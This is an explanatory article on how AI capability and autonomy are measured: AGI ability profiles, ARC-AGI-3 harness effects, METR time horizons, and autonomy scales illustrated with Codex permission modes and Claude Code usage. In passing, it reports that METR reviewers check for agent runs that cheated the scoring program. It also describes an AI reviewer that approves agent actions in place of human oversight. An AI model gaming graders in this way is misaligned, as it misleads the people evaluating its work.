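Raising the memory storage score from 0% to 1% raises the geometric mean from 0% to 39%, even though no user could tell the two systems apart. Replacing the zero with 0.01% instead gives 24%, and 0.0001% gives 15%. Fourati also replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, and reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5 (starting from a total of 58%, one point higher than the published one). That 16% therefore depends a lot on the number chosen to keep the mean from being zero.

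To avoid relying on any single value of *p*, Fourati averages the result over all values from −1 to 1. By this measure, GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%. He also considers a hypothetical successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% on memory storage and is otherwise unchanged. On the row above, this would raise the ordinary average by three points, to 60%, but the geometric mean would rise from 0% to 54%. Developers who wanted a better ordinary average could work on whichever ability was easiest to improve, but with a stricter mean they would have more reason to work on the weakest one.

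It is hard to say how strict the mean should be, and Fourati's outside evidence doesn't settle it. He points out that GPT-5's 24% is closer than 58% to its results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles on which versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18%. But a percentage of puzzles solved and a mean of ten ability scores are different quantities, so they need not match. Harder puzzles would have favoured an even stricter mean.

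The stricter means also depend heavily on how researchers divide up the abilities. If Hendrycks and colleagues had treated memory storage and memory retrieval as one ability, GPT-5 would have scored 20% on it, halfway between 0% and 40%. The ordinary average of the nine resulting scores would be 61%, about the same as before, but the geometric mean would again go from 0% to 54%. So Fourati is right that an average hides gaps, but his alternative makes the result depend more on whether each category is a separate, essential ability. Printing all ten scores avoids the problem but doesn't give readers a single number to quote.

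### Whether human categories fit machines

The case for using human categories is that people are the only example of general intelligence that researchers agree on. Tests designed for people also cover abilities that AI developers might not think to check, such as memory storage.

Human tests can be short, though, because, as Fourati notes, people who do well on one broad ability tend to do well on the others. A psychologist who sees a child do well on a few puzzles can therefore guess quite safely that the child will cope with many other tasks. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and none in memory storage, so its abilities clearly don't go together as human ones usually do. A test item may therefore predict much less about a model than about a person. Researchers could check how AI abilities group together by doing factor analysis on many AI systems, and the groups might not be these ten.

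The boundaries are also in odd places for a machine. A person's long-term memory is in their head, but a harness can save a model's notes to a file and search it a week later. This works around a missing ability if the assessor is judging the model, but it might be the ability itself if the assessor is judging the whole system. Speed is also awkward because its tests include reaction time and how fluently a system moves a mouse pointer, which may depend more on the server and the software than on the model's intelligence.

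Requiring a score of 100% creates another problem. A well-educated adult who has been deaf since birth would lose most of the 10% for auditory processing, but nobody would conclude that this person lacks general intelligence. Under the same requirement, an AI system that could do everything except hear would fall short of AGI. The profile seems most useful as a checklist of weaknesses, and much less reliable as a measure of how far a system is from AGI.

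### Intelligence as efficient learning

A system can score highly for coverage, or on most of the ten abilities, because its developers gave it an enormous amount of practice. The computer scientist François Chollet argued in 2019 that skill acquired this way is poor evidence of intelligence. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much experience it needed.

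If two people play a card game equally well, one after five games and the other after 5,000, they would score the same on a test of skill. Under Chollet's definition, the first would score far higher, provided that they started with the same knowledge. The formal measure by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter adds up how well an agent achieves goals across all computable environments but, unlike Chollet's, doesn't account for the experience the agent needed to get there.

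The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI series of tests applies this idea. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by the foundation, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. On this view, a general system must be able to learn to translate Portuguese contracts about as quickly as a person would, but it doesn't need to know how already.

In each puzzle of the first two versions, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The rules vary from puzzle to puzzle, so memorising old answers shouldn't help. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report, explains that only results on unpublished puzzles count as official scores, to reduce the risk that a system has seen the puzzles before. Each puzzle in the second version was solved by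 at least two members of the public without training. This shows that people can solve each puzzle, but a typical person may not be able to solve them all.

Models eventually became good at these puzzles, though not always in a way that would rate highly under Chollet's definition. The winners of the 2025 competition scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 and needed hundreds of thousands of artificial practice examples to do so. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 had reached 95.8%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

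### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple video games. According to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, the player receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours, and a set of permitted actions at each step. The player isn't told which shapes are objects, what the actions do or how to win. It has to try things, form a theory of how the game works, guess the goal and then plan how to reach it.

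The score depends on how many actions the player takes, because Chollet's definition counts experience and each action is a piece of experience. A system that finishes a level after thousands of random moves therefore scores lower than one that works out the rules quickly. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public try the games, and the standard for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. A system scores 100% if it completes every level of every game without exceeding the standard.

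This makes the human score easy to misread. At the launch, ARC Prize (2026) reported that people scored 100% and leading AI models 0.26%. The 100% is a standard based on successful attempts, and a person who gave up halfway through a game would score much less. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. The models were still far behind, but much closer to an ordinary person than they appeared from the launch figures.

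They didn't stay behind for long. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7, the best models available from OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, and later that month Claude Opus 5 set a record of 30.2%, as ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports. In September, ARC Prize published two very different scores for GPT-6 Astra.

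### One model with two scores

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another. The main difference was what the model could remember between moves.

Like other current models, Astra produces a long chain of reasoning before it acts. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that the standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. It discards the rest of the reasoning after each request, so Astra must work things out again unless its notes are good. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the provider adapter, keeps the reasoning and condenses it when the conversation gets long.

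Remembering helped Astra more than thinking longer did. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", but only 62.7% in the standard harness at maximum effort. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $18,800 compared with $26,100. On the games that Astra solved both with the adapter and in the standard harness, ARC Prize found that the adapter used 49% fewer tokens (the small chunks of text that models process) and was about 3.7 times faster, presumably because the model didn't have to repeat its work.

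Other models show similar gaps. The table combines ARC Prize's own figures with those from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a report on the foundation's results for the year.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

ARC Prize's list doesn't label the 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2, but it is almost certainly an adapter score, since the model's standard-harness score is so much lower. GPT-6.2 Astra scores highest of the four models with the adapter, while Claude Fable 5.2 leads by almost 11 points in the standard harness.

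Comparing scores from different columns gives a false picture of progress. Many news reports in September compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, and TNW admits that its own first article did too. Sol's score came from the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. That is still an eightfold rise in about two months. OpenAI had already found that Sol's score on the published games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when it could keep its reasoning.

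Zeng and colleagues built a harness, Schema, that makes a model write each game's rules as a computer program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan moves. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on the published games with Schema. If the first score on a game was below 80, Schema tried again with more reasoning and kept the better result, which raises the overall score somewhat. The designers could also study the published games while building the harness. Even so, the rise from 13% to 95% with the same model is far too large for a second try to explain.

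Which of Astra's two scores to use depends on the question. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in it. The adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer built. For a comparison with people, the adapter seems fairer in one respect, because the human testers didn't forget their thoughts after every move. But the 62.7% is the better measure of how well Astra copes when it has to decide for itself what to remember.

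Giving a model too much help makes its comparison with humans unfair. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to navigate the maze, another to handle combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. The human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so ARC Prize attributes these results to the model and its tools together.

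### What a perfect score leaves untested

With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games, and acknowledges that this was wrong. By the test's measure, Astra learns unfamiliar games at least as efficiently as people do, which is strong evidence against the idea that such models can only repeat what they have practised.

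ARC Prize nevertheless warns against calling Astra AGI on this basis. It said at the launch that a top score wouldn't be "proof of achieving AGI". The games are small, their rules are fixed, the same action always has the same effect, and each has a definite way to win. Someone starting a new job, by contrast, has to cope with colleagues who change their minds and aims nobody has stated properly. A definition of AGI that includes "any skill a human can" acquire covers both kinds of learning, but the games test only the first.

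ARC Prize has been open that its series is meant to measure the gap that remains between AI and AGI. It deliberately looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, so releasing new versions fits that purpose, even if it could seem like moving the goalposts. A fourth version, planned for early 2027, will test whether systems can come up with genuinely new ideas, according to Faisal. Because of how the tasks are chosen, low scores exaggerate how far behind AI is in general. When GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, for example, it had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics. For the same reason, closing one of these gaps doesn't show that there are no others.

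High scores don't necessarily require much breadth, either. Faisal reports that a team called Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.6%, using a system built for the purpose. A model with only 76 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns; leading models have vastly more) scored 36% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard after training from scratch, though a model that small probably can't write a decent email. When a general-purpose model such as Astra does well, the evidence for its generality comes partly from everything else it can do, so the range of tasks tested still matters.

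The scoring also leaves out most of a system's experience. It counts the actions Astra takes in a game, but not the text and other data it learned from beforehand. People bring a lifetime of experience too, and ARC Prize tries to make the comparison fair by designing games that need only very basic knowledge. But it can't rule out that a developer has trained a model on thousands of similar games. Keeping the games unpublished stops a model from memorising the answers, but not from getting practice at this style of game, and under Chollet's definition that practice would count against the model.

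Finally, ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can learn a game while playing it, not whether it remembers the game a week later. Remembering the game is closer to what Hendrycks and colleagues call long-term memory storage, on which GPT-5 scored zero. A system that forgot each game as soon as it ended could still score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, but an employer would have to teach it the job again every day.

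## Measuring how long a task a system can complete

A system that learns unfamiliar games quickly may still fail to finish a long piece of ordinary work. To finish it, the system must also plan, choose and use tools, keep track of what it has done, and notice and recover from its mistakes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, observes in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that agents often seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the skills or knowledge needed for single steps.

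Researchers can test parts of this ability separately. *Defining AI Agents* describes a "Tool Dexterity Index", in which an agent gains one point for each good use of a tool, loses one point for each misuse, and loses half a point each time it ignores a better tool. The score is the total divided by the number of opportunities. An agent that chose well eight times out of ten, misused one tool and overlooked another would score 0.65. But that agent would have failed at its job if the misuse sent a customer's invoice to a stranger, so evaluators also need to test whole tasks.

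Small failure rates compound, as in the twelve-step Lisbon booking, and the effect is much larger over hundreds of steps. If a task has *n* steps that each succeed with probability *r*, and errors are independent and are not corrected, the chance of finishing is *r*ⁿ.

| Reliability of each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
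| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Making errors ten times rarer lets a system do tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success. Catching and fixing errors works just as well. Suppose an agent gets 99% of its steps right, and catches and fixes nine in ten of its mistakes. Only one step in 1,000 then leaves a mistake behind, so its chance of finishing 100 steps without a remaining mistake rises from 37% to 90%. Mistakes are easier to catch and fix in some kinds of work than in others. A programming agent can run its code and see that it crashes, but an agent that emails the wrong client may get no warning and can't take the message back.

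### From stopwatch to curve

Steps are a poor unit of length, because one agent may write an entire program in a single action while another writes it line by line. METR instead measures a task by how long it takes a skilled person. A system's **time horizon** is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a stated probability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how to find it:

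1. **Collect tasks of very different lengths.** The suite that METR (2026) introduced in January has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They range from a few seconds to more than 20 hours, and 31 of them take eight hours or longer.
2. **Time skilled people.** METR pays professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs two hours and another eight, the task counts as four hours long. Where METR has no reliable time, it generally uses an expert's estimate.
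3. **Run the agent.** METR puts the model in a harness and gives it several tries at each task, usually six or eight, which a program marks as passes or failures. Reviewers then look for runs in which the agent cheated the scoring program.
4. **Fit a curve.** METR plots success against the logarithm of task length, so that going from one hour to two counts as much as going from one minute to two. It then finds the S-shaped logistic curve that best fits the results, giving less weight to each task that has many close relatives in the suite.
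5. **Read off the horizons.** The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve predicts success half the time, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts success four times out of five.

The curve, as METR (2026) sets it out in a note on modelling assumptions, is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln *h* − ln *t*)))

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the task's length, *h* is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is 50%. Solving for the length at which *p* is 80% gives

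80% horizon = *h* × (1/4)^(1/β)

The horizon measures a task's difficulty, not how long the system runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a system with an eight-hour horizon may need much less than eight hours. Combining separate small tasks does not make a longer one, so METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. An eight-hour task might instead involve debugging a complicated program, where each fix reveals a new problem.

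### Two ways to get from 50% to 80%

Suppose a system has a 50% horizon of eight hours and its curve has a slope of 0.6 per doubling, so β × ln 2 is 0.6 and β is about 0.87. The 80% horizon is then 8 × (1/4)^(1/0.87), or about 1.6 hours. A manager who can accept one failure in five should give this system tasks of about an hour and a half.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler model in 2025. He suggested that an agent might have a constant chance of failing during each minute that the task would take a person, much as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. The chance of success then halves with every additional *h* of task length:

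*p* = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

Setting *p* to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of *t* = *h* × log₂(1.25), or about 0.32*h*. The ratio between the 80% and 50% horizons is therefore fixed in Ord's model, while in METR's it varies with the slope.

| Success required | Logistic curve, slope 0.6 | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| 80% | 1.6 hours | 2.6 hours |
| 90% | 38 minutes | 73 minutes |
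| 99% | 2.4 minutes | 7 minutes |

The models' predictions also differ for tasks beyond the horizon. On a 32-hour task, this system has a 23% chance of success under the logistic curve, but only 6% under a constant failure rate. This difference could matter more than the one at 80% to someone who can run an agent many times and check the results.

METR's results don't fit the constant rate well. In March 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Ord's ratio would make its 80% horizon almost four hours, but METR's figure was only a little over one hour. Part of the gap comes from METR's choice of curve. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures on them flatten the whole curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. METR found that reasonable alternatives could lower recent models' 50% horizons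 by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. If both changes applied in full to Opus 4.6, its ratio would be only a little below Ord's 0.32.

One alternative METR tried, a Weibull survival curve, lets the risk of failure rise or fall as a task goes on. Ord's constant rate is a special case of it. When METR hid some groups of tasks and predicted the results from the rest, the Weibull curve did about as well as the usual one. A logistic curve with the same slope for every AI model predicted best. The shared slope also makes the ratio between the horizons constant, as Ord's model does, though not necessarily at 0.32.

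Length isn't the only thing that makes a task hard. METR's 50% horizon for GPT-5 was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded on all six tries for about a third of the tasks, failed on all six for another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each try had been an independent coin toss, it would have passed all six on only one task in 64. A 50% horizon therefore partly reflects how many tasks of about that length a system can do at all.

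### The published horizons and their margins

Horizons have grown very fast. METR's figure was about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), a METR employee, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the number shouldn't be taken literally. The suite has few very long tasks, and their lengths are more often guesses than measurements. If a system passes most of them, METR has very little evidence of the task length at which the system's success rate would start to fall.

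A few tasks can therefore change a result substantially. Leaving out the tasks that METR has published, about 15% of the suite, cuts the estimate for Opus 4.6 from just under 12 hours to about seven. Most of the drop comes from a few machine-learning tasks in a set called RE-Bench, on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the published tasks, so the model may simply be very good at that kind of work.

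The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The tasks that look longest probably include many whose lengths METR has overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the best models. Correcting for this might lower them by about 30%, though METR can't rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%. METR may also underestimate horizons because it averages only successful human attempts. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

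Estimates of the growth rate are more reliable than estimates of the horizons themselves. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but no variation changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. An error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every model's horizon, so the doubling time stays the same. Changing the tasks has a larger effect. When METR (2026) moved to its 228-task suite, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

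By the spring, the suite could no longer reliably measure the best models. METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit for what the model could do. But METR saw it occasionally misread nuanced instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on a more open-ended research task. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented an updated set of evaluations. The new set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

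### Clean tasks and messy jobs

METR says that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean a system can do a professional's daily work. The people it times are new to each task, and someone who already knows the project might finish an "eight-hour" task much sooner. The tasks also come with complete instructions and a definite test of success, whereas most jobs involve other people and produce results that a program can't grade.

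METR found that agents did worse on the messier tasks in its suite, and that their performance dropped substantially when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. For example, a program can pass all its tests and still be so badly organised that it is hard to maintain.

*How to game the METR plot* adds that the suite measures what AI companies are already training for. The article counted only 14 tasks in the range of lengths it considered most relevant, mostly cybersecurity contests and machine-learning problems. A company could therefore lengthen its model's horizon considerably by training on similar problems. The article doesn't accuse anyone of doing this to improve a score. Companies have good commercial reasons to train models for such work, and doing so for those reasons would lengthen the horizon just as much.

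Companies' records of their own work are a useful check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents perform inside the company. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that, without human help, the agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). These tasks are all technical work inside one company, so a single time horizon can hide large differences even within software.

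Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such data discredit the long horizons. He compares the companies' results with horizons that forecasters estimated from the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the best models of September 2026, these estimates imply an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's in-house figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about nine minutes). Comparing horizons for the same models reduces the ratios to 33 and 41.

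These ratios probably overstate how wrong METR's measurements are. Naam compares against an extrapolation from another index, not against horizons that METR measured. The comparison also uses the 80% success level, where occasional failures on easy tasks have a very large effect. The gap looks much smaller at the 50% level, since OpenAI's agents completed nearly half of the tasks lasting two to four hours. Part of the remaining gap may come from measuring task length differently. If OpenAI based its task lengths on how fast its own researchers work, a two-hour task there could contain as much work as a full day for METR's newcomers. Still, the data support Naam's point that nobody should treat a benchmark horizon as the length of job an AI system can be given unchecked.

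### Beyond software

METR estimated horizons for several kinds of work. The horizons grew exponentially in each field, but their lengths differed greatly. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, so a system could have a horizon of ten hours in one kind of work and a few minutes in another.

A single model's scores can also vary widely between kinds of task. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) collects the scores that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra. The model scored 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems with checkable answers. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether an agent can operate a computer, and only 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of automating office work. A model can therefore be nearly perfect at very hard mathematics and still fail more than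 half of a set of office tasks. These percentages depend on how long and how awkward the chosen tasks are, so they don't establish that Astra's horizon is shorter in an office than in a code repository.

Newer models haven't closed the gap. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its capabilities index. Tasks that depend on judgment seem especially hard. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. It also reports that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

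A long time horizon on software tasks is therefore good evidence about other work with clear instructions and quick feedback, but weak evidence about work that lacks them. Employers who want to know how well a system does bookkeeping would learn more from testing it on 50 bookkeeping tasks of different lengths than from a more precise METR estimate of its time horizon.

### Scoring depth and breadth separately

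*OS-MAP* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is a computer-use benchmark that separates the difficulty of tasks from their variety. Its 416 tasks cover 15 desktop applications, and each task has one of five levels of depth.

| Level | What the agent has to do | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Carry out single actions, such as clicks, that the user specifies | 25 |
| L2 | Plan and reach a stated goal in predictable conditions | 234 |
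| L3 | Adapt when something unexpected happens | 115 |
| L4 | Divide a large goal into parts and coordinate tools and applications | 42 |
| L5 | Anticipate the user's needs and act without a request | 0 |

One of their examples is a desktop wallpaper that changes every day. At L1, the user might tell the agent which menu to click. At L2, the user might ask for a new wallpaper and step in if a window blocked the menu. At L3, the agent would deal with the window without help. An L4 agent could find the pictures, write a program to switch between them daily and check that it worked.

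Breadth has three grades. A narrow agent handles one scenario, such as managing a calendar. A domain-level agent handles several scenarios in one of six areas of life, such as work or entertainment, and a general agent does so in most or all of the six. Breadth is one axis of a grid, so an agent that can manage a calendar whatever goes wrong falls in a different square from one that does simple chores in all six areas.

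The grid is more informative than a total score. An agent that passed every L1 and L2 task and nothing else would score 62%, even though it would need help whenever a window popped up. In 2025, the best agent scored 11.4% overall and almost nothing at the higher levels. That result is far out of date, but the design is still useful.

The weakness of these levels is that they combine what an agent can do with what the user lets it decide. At L1 the user makes every decision, so a highly capable agent would have to follow the same instructions as a poor one. METR's horizon avoids this problem, but an employer can't learn from it how much freedom a system has in use or where its goals come from. METR chooses the goal of every task in its suite, so even a horizon of a year would be no evidence that a system sets its own goals.

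## Rating autonomy: how much is left to the system

A company that advertises a coding agent as "working autonomously for eight hours" could mean that the agent can finish eight hours of work without getting stuck. It could also mean that nobody has to approve what the agent does in that time. Either can be true without the other. People use "autonomous" in at least four ways:

- Working without help: the system can carry a long task to its end alone, which is what time horizons measure.
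- Acting without approval: people let the system decide and act without asking them.
- Learning from experience: in a passage that Raji and Bashir (2026), in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, quote from Russell and Norvig's standard AI textbook, an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge and not on what it perceives and learns.
- Choosing its own aims: Franklin and Graesser, in 1997, defined an autonomous agent as one that acts "in pursuit of its own agenda".

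An old-fashioned program might pay every invoice under 500 euros without human approval or checks. But it would fail on an unfamiliar invoice format, it learns nothing, and its owner chose its aim. By Russell and Norvig's standard, it has no autonomy.

The same agent can need more or less approval, as in the Lisbon booking, so how much it does without approval should be rated separately. Most autonomy scales try to do this, but they tend to mix in other things.

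### From undersea vehicles to AI agents

The engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published an early ten-level scale in 1978, for remote-controlled undersea vehicles. At level 5, the computer chooses an action and carries it out if a person approves. At level 6, it announces the action and goes ahead unless the person stops it. The computer may choose the same action at both levels, but if the person doesn't respond, it acts only at level 6. At level 10, the computer decides whether to do the job and whether to tell anyone.

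The car industry uses the Society of Automotive Engineers' six levels of driving automation, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel summarise in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. At Level 2 the driver must stay engaged. At Level 3 the car handles everything under certain conditions, but the driver must be ready to take over. A Level 4 car needs no driver under those conditions, and a Level 5 car needs none anywhere. The step from Level 4 to Level 5 only adds roads and weather in which the car can drive itself, so the top of the scale measures generality (within driving) as much as autonomy.

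Three more recent scales cover AI systems in general.

| Level | Morris and colleagues: the AI's role | Feng and colleagues: the user's role | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel: degree of autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI | (no such level) | None |
| 1 | Tool | Operator | Restricted: one automated task |
| 2 | Consultant | Collaborator | Partial: the person must be ready to take control |
| 3 | Collaborator | Consultant | Intermediate: the person gives input on critical decisions |
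| 4 | Expert | Approver | High: the person steps in only outside certain circumstances |
| 5 | Agent | Observer | Full: no oversight or control |

The term "consultant" can mislead because Morris and colleagues use it for the AI, while Feng and colleagues use it for the user. In Morris and colleagues' usage, the AI does something substantial only when a person asks, such as summarising a set of documents. Feng and colleagues describe an agent that runs the project and asks the user for advice, which leaves much more to the system.

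Feng and colleagues illustrate their levels by giving the same agent, with the same model and tools, the same request to explain how generative AI has affected the US economy. Only the user's role changes. An operator plans and does the research, while the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports. A collaborator edits the plan, splits the work with the agent and can take over any part of it. A consultant can comment, pause the agent and ask for changes, but can't take over the work. An approver hears from the agent only when it needs something like a password or a decision on the report's format. An observer can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

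The three scales don't measure quite the same thing. Feng and colleagues rate how far developers have designed an agent to work without its user, which is close to rating how much it is allowed to do alone. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who adapted their levels from the driving scale, describe what a system "can" do without direction, so a low rating might mean that it isn't able to work alone or that nobody lets it. Another scale, in *Separating Capability from Permission*, rates only what an organisation allows. Its levels, A1 to A5, are easy to confuse with Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's, which run from A.0 to A.5.

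Despite these flaws, the ratings show that a more autonomous system is not always more general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate Waymo's self-driving car A.4 for autonomy and ChatGPT-3.5 only A.2, but on their six-level scale of generality they rate the car G.2 and the chatbot G.3. They rate both AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 with tools A.3 for autonomy, although AlphaGo can only play Go.

### One coding agent under three settings

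OpenAI's coding agent Codex has three permission settings, which Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. In Default mode, Codex can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run commands within set limits. Anything outside the limits, such as most network connections, needs the user's approval. In Auto-review mode, a separate AI agent approves or denies those actions in the user's place. In Full Access mode, the software enforces no limits.

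Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the difference with 10,000 actions from internal use at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the limits. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user in Default mode. Auto-review approved 713 of them and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

| Setting | Stops for a person per 10,000 actions | Morris and colleagues | Feng and colleagues | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel |
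|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 720 | 4, Expert | L4, approver | A.3 |
| Auto-review | 3 | 4, Expert | L4, approver | A.4 |
| Full Access | None required | 5, Agent | L5, observer | A.5 |

The model can be identical in all three rows. Some of the ratings are debatable. Full Access reaches L5 only if the user leaves Codex alone. On a strict reading, an L5 agent gives its user no control except the off-switch, so if the user can still send Codex a correction, it stays at L4.

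A bigger problem is that two of the scales give Default and Auto-review the same rating, even though one interrupts the user 240 times as often as the other. In both modes, Codex does the work and the user only has to respond when it stops. A description of an agent's autonomy should therefore include how often it stops as well as its level.

The result also depends on what counts as the system. Under Auto-review, the coding agent alone still needs approval, but that approval comes from another AI, so the two agents together need almost no human approval.

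### Separating the need for help from the ability to finish

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) introduces TCR@*k*, the share of tasks that an agent completes with at most *k* human interventions per task. When *k* is zero, the agent gets no human help or approval. When *k* is unlimited, TCR@*k* measures only whether the agent can solve the tasks.

Suppose two agents each attempt 100 tasks and complete 90.

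| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Completed with no interventions | 60 | 10 |
| Completed with one | 20 | 20 |
| Completed with two | 10 | 60 |
| TCR@0 | 60% | 10% |
| TCR@1 | 80% | 30% |
| TCR@2 | 90% | 90% |
| Total interventions on completed tasks | 40 | 140 |

An ordinary benchmark that allowed human intervention would give both agents 90%. But agent B would need a person nearby most of the time, while agent A could do well over half of its work unattended.

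Feng and colleagues propose a similar test, called an assisted evaluation. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it doesn't reach a chosen success rate, a standby user approves or rejects its actions in the next round, offers advice in the one after, and so on until it passes. The least user involvement the agent needs to pass determines its autonomy level.

This fits awkwardly with their view that autonomy is a design decision. An agent that can do everything alone would pass the opening round and rate L5, even if its developer sells it with compulsory approvals. Testers could fix this by leaving the approvals switched on. The agent would then wait for an answer that never came, fail the round and correctly get a lower rating.

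### How much autonomy agents get in practice

*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, which covers 30 agents, finds that autonomy can vary a lot within one product, so a product's name isn't enough to determine its level either. On business platforms, users often built an agent with AI assistance at L1 or L2, and the finished agent then ran at L3 to L5, triggered by an event such as an incoming email. Agents that operate a web browser were at L4 or L5, and users had few chances to step in once they had started.

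*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports how much autonomy users give Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when Claude starts until it stops.) In Sheridan and Verplank's terms, they were moving from level 5 towards level 6, from approving actions beforehand to stopping the ones they didn't like.

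The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Claude also limited its own autonomy by stopping to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it.

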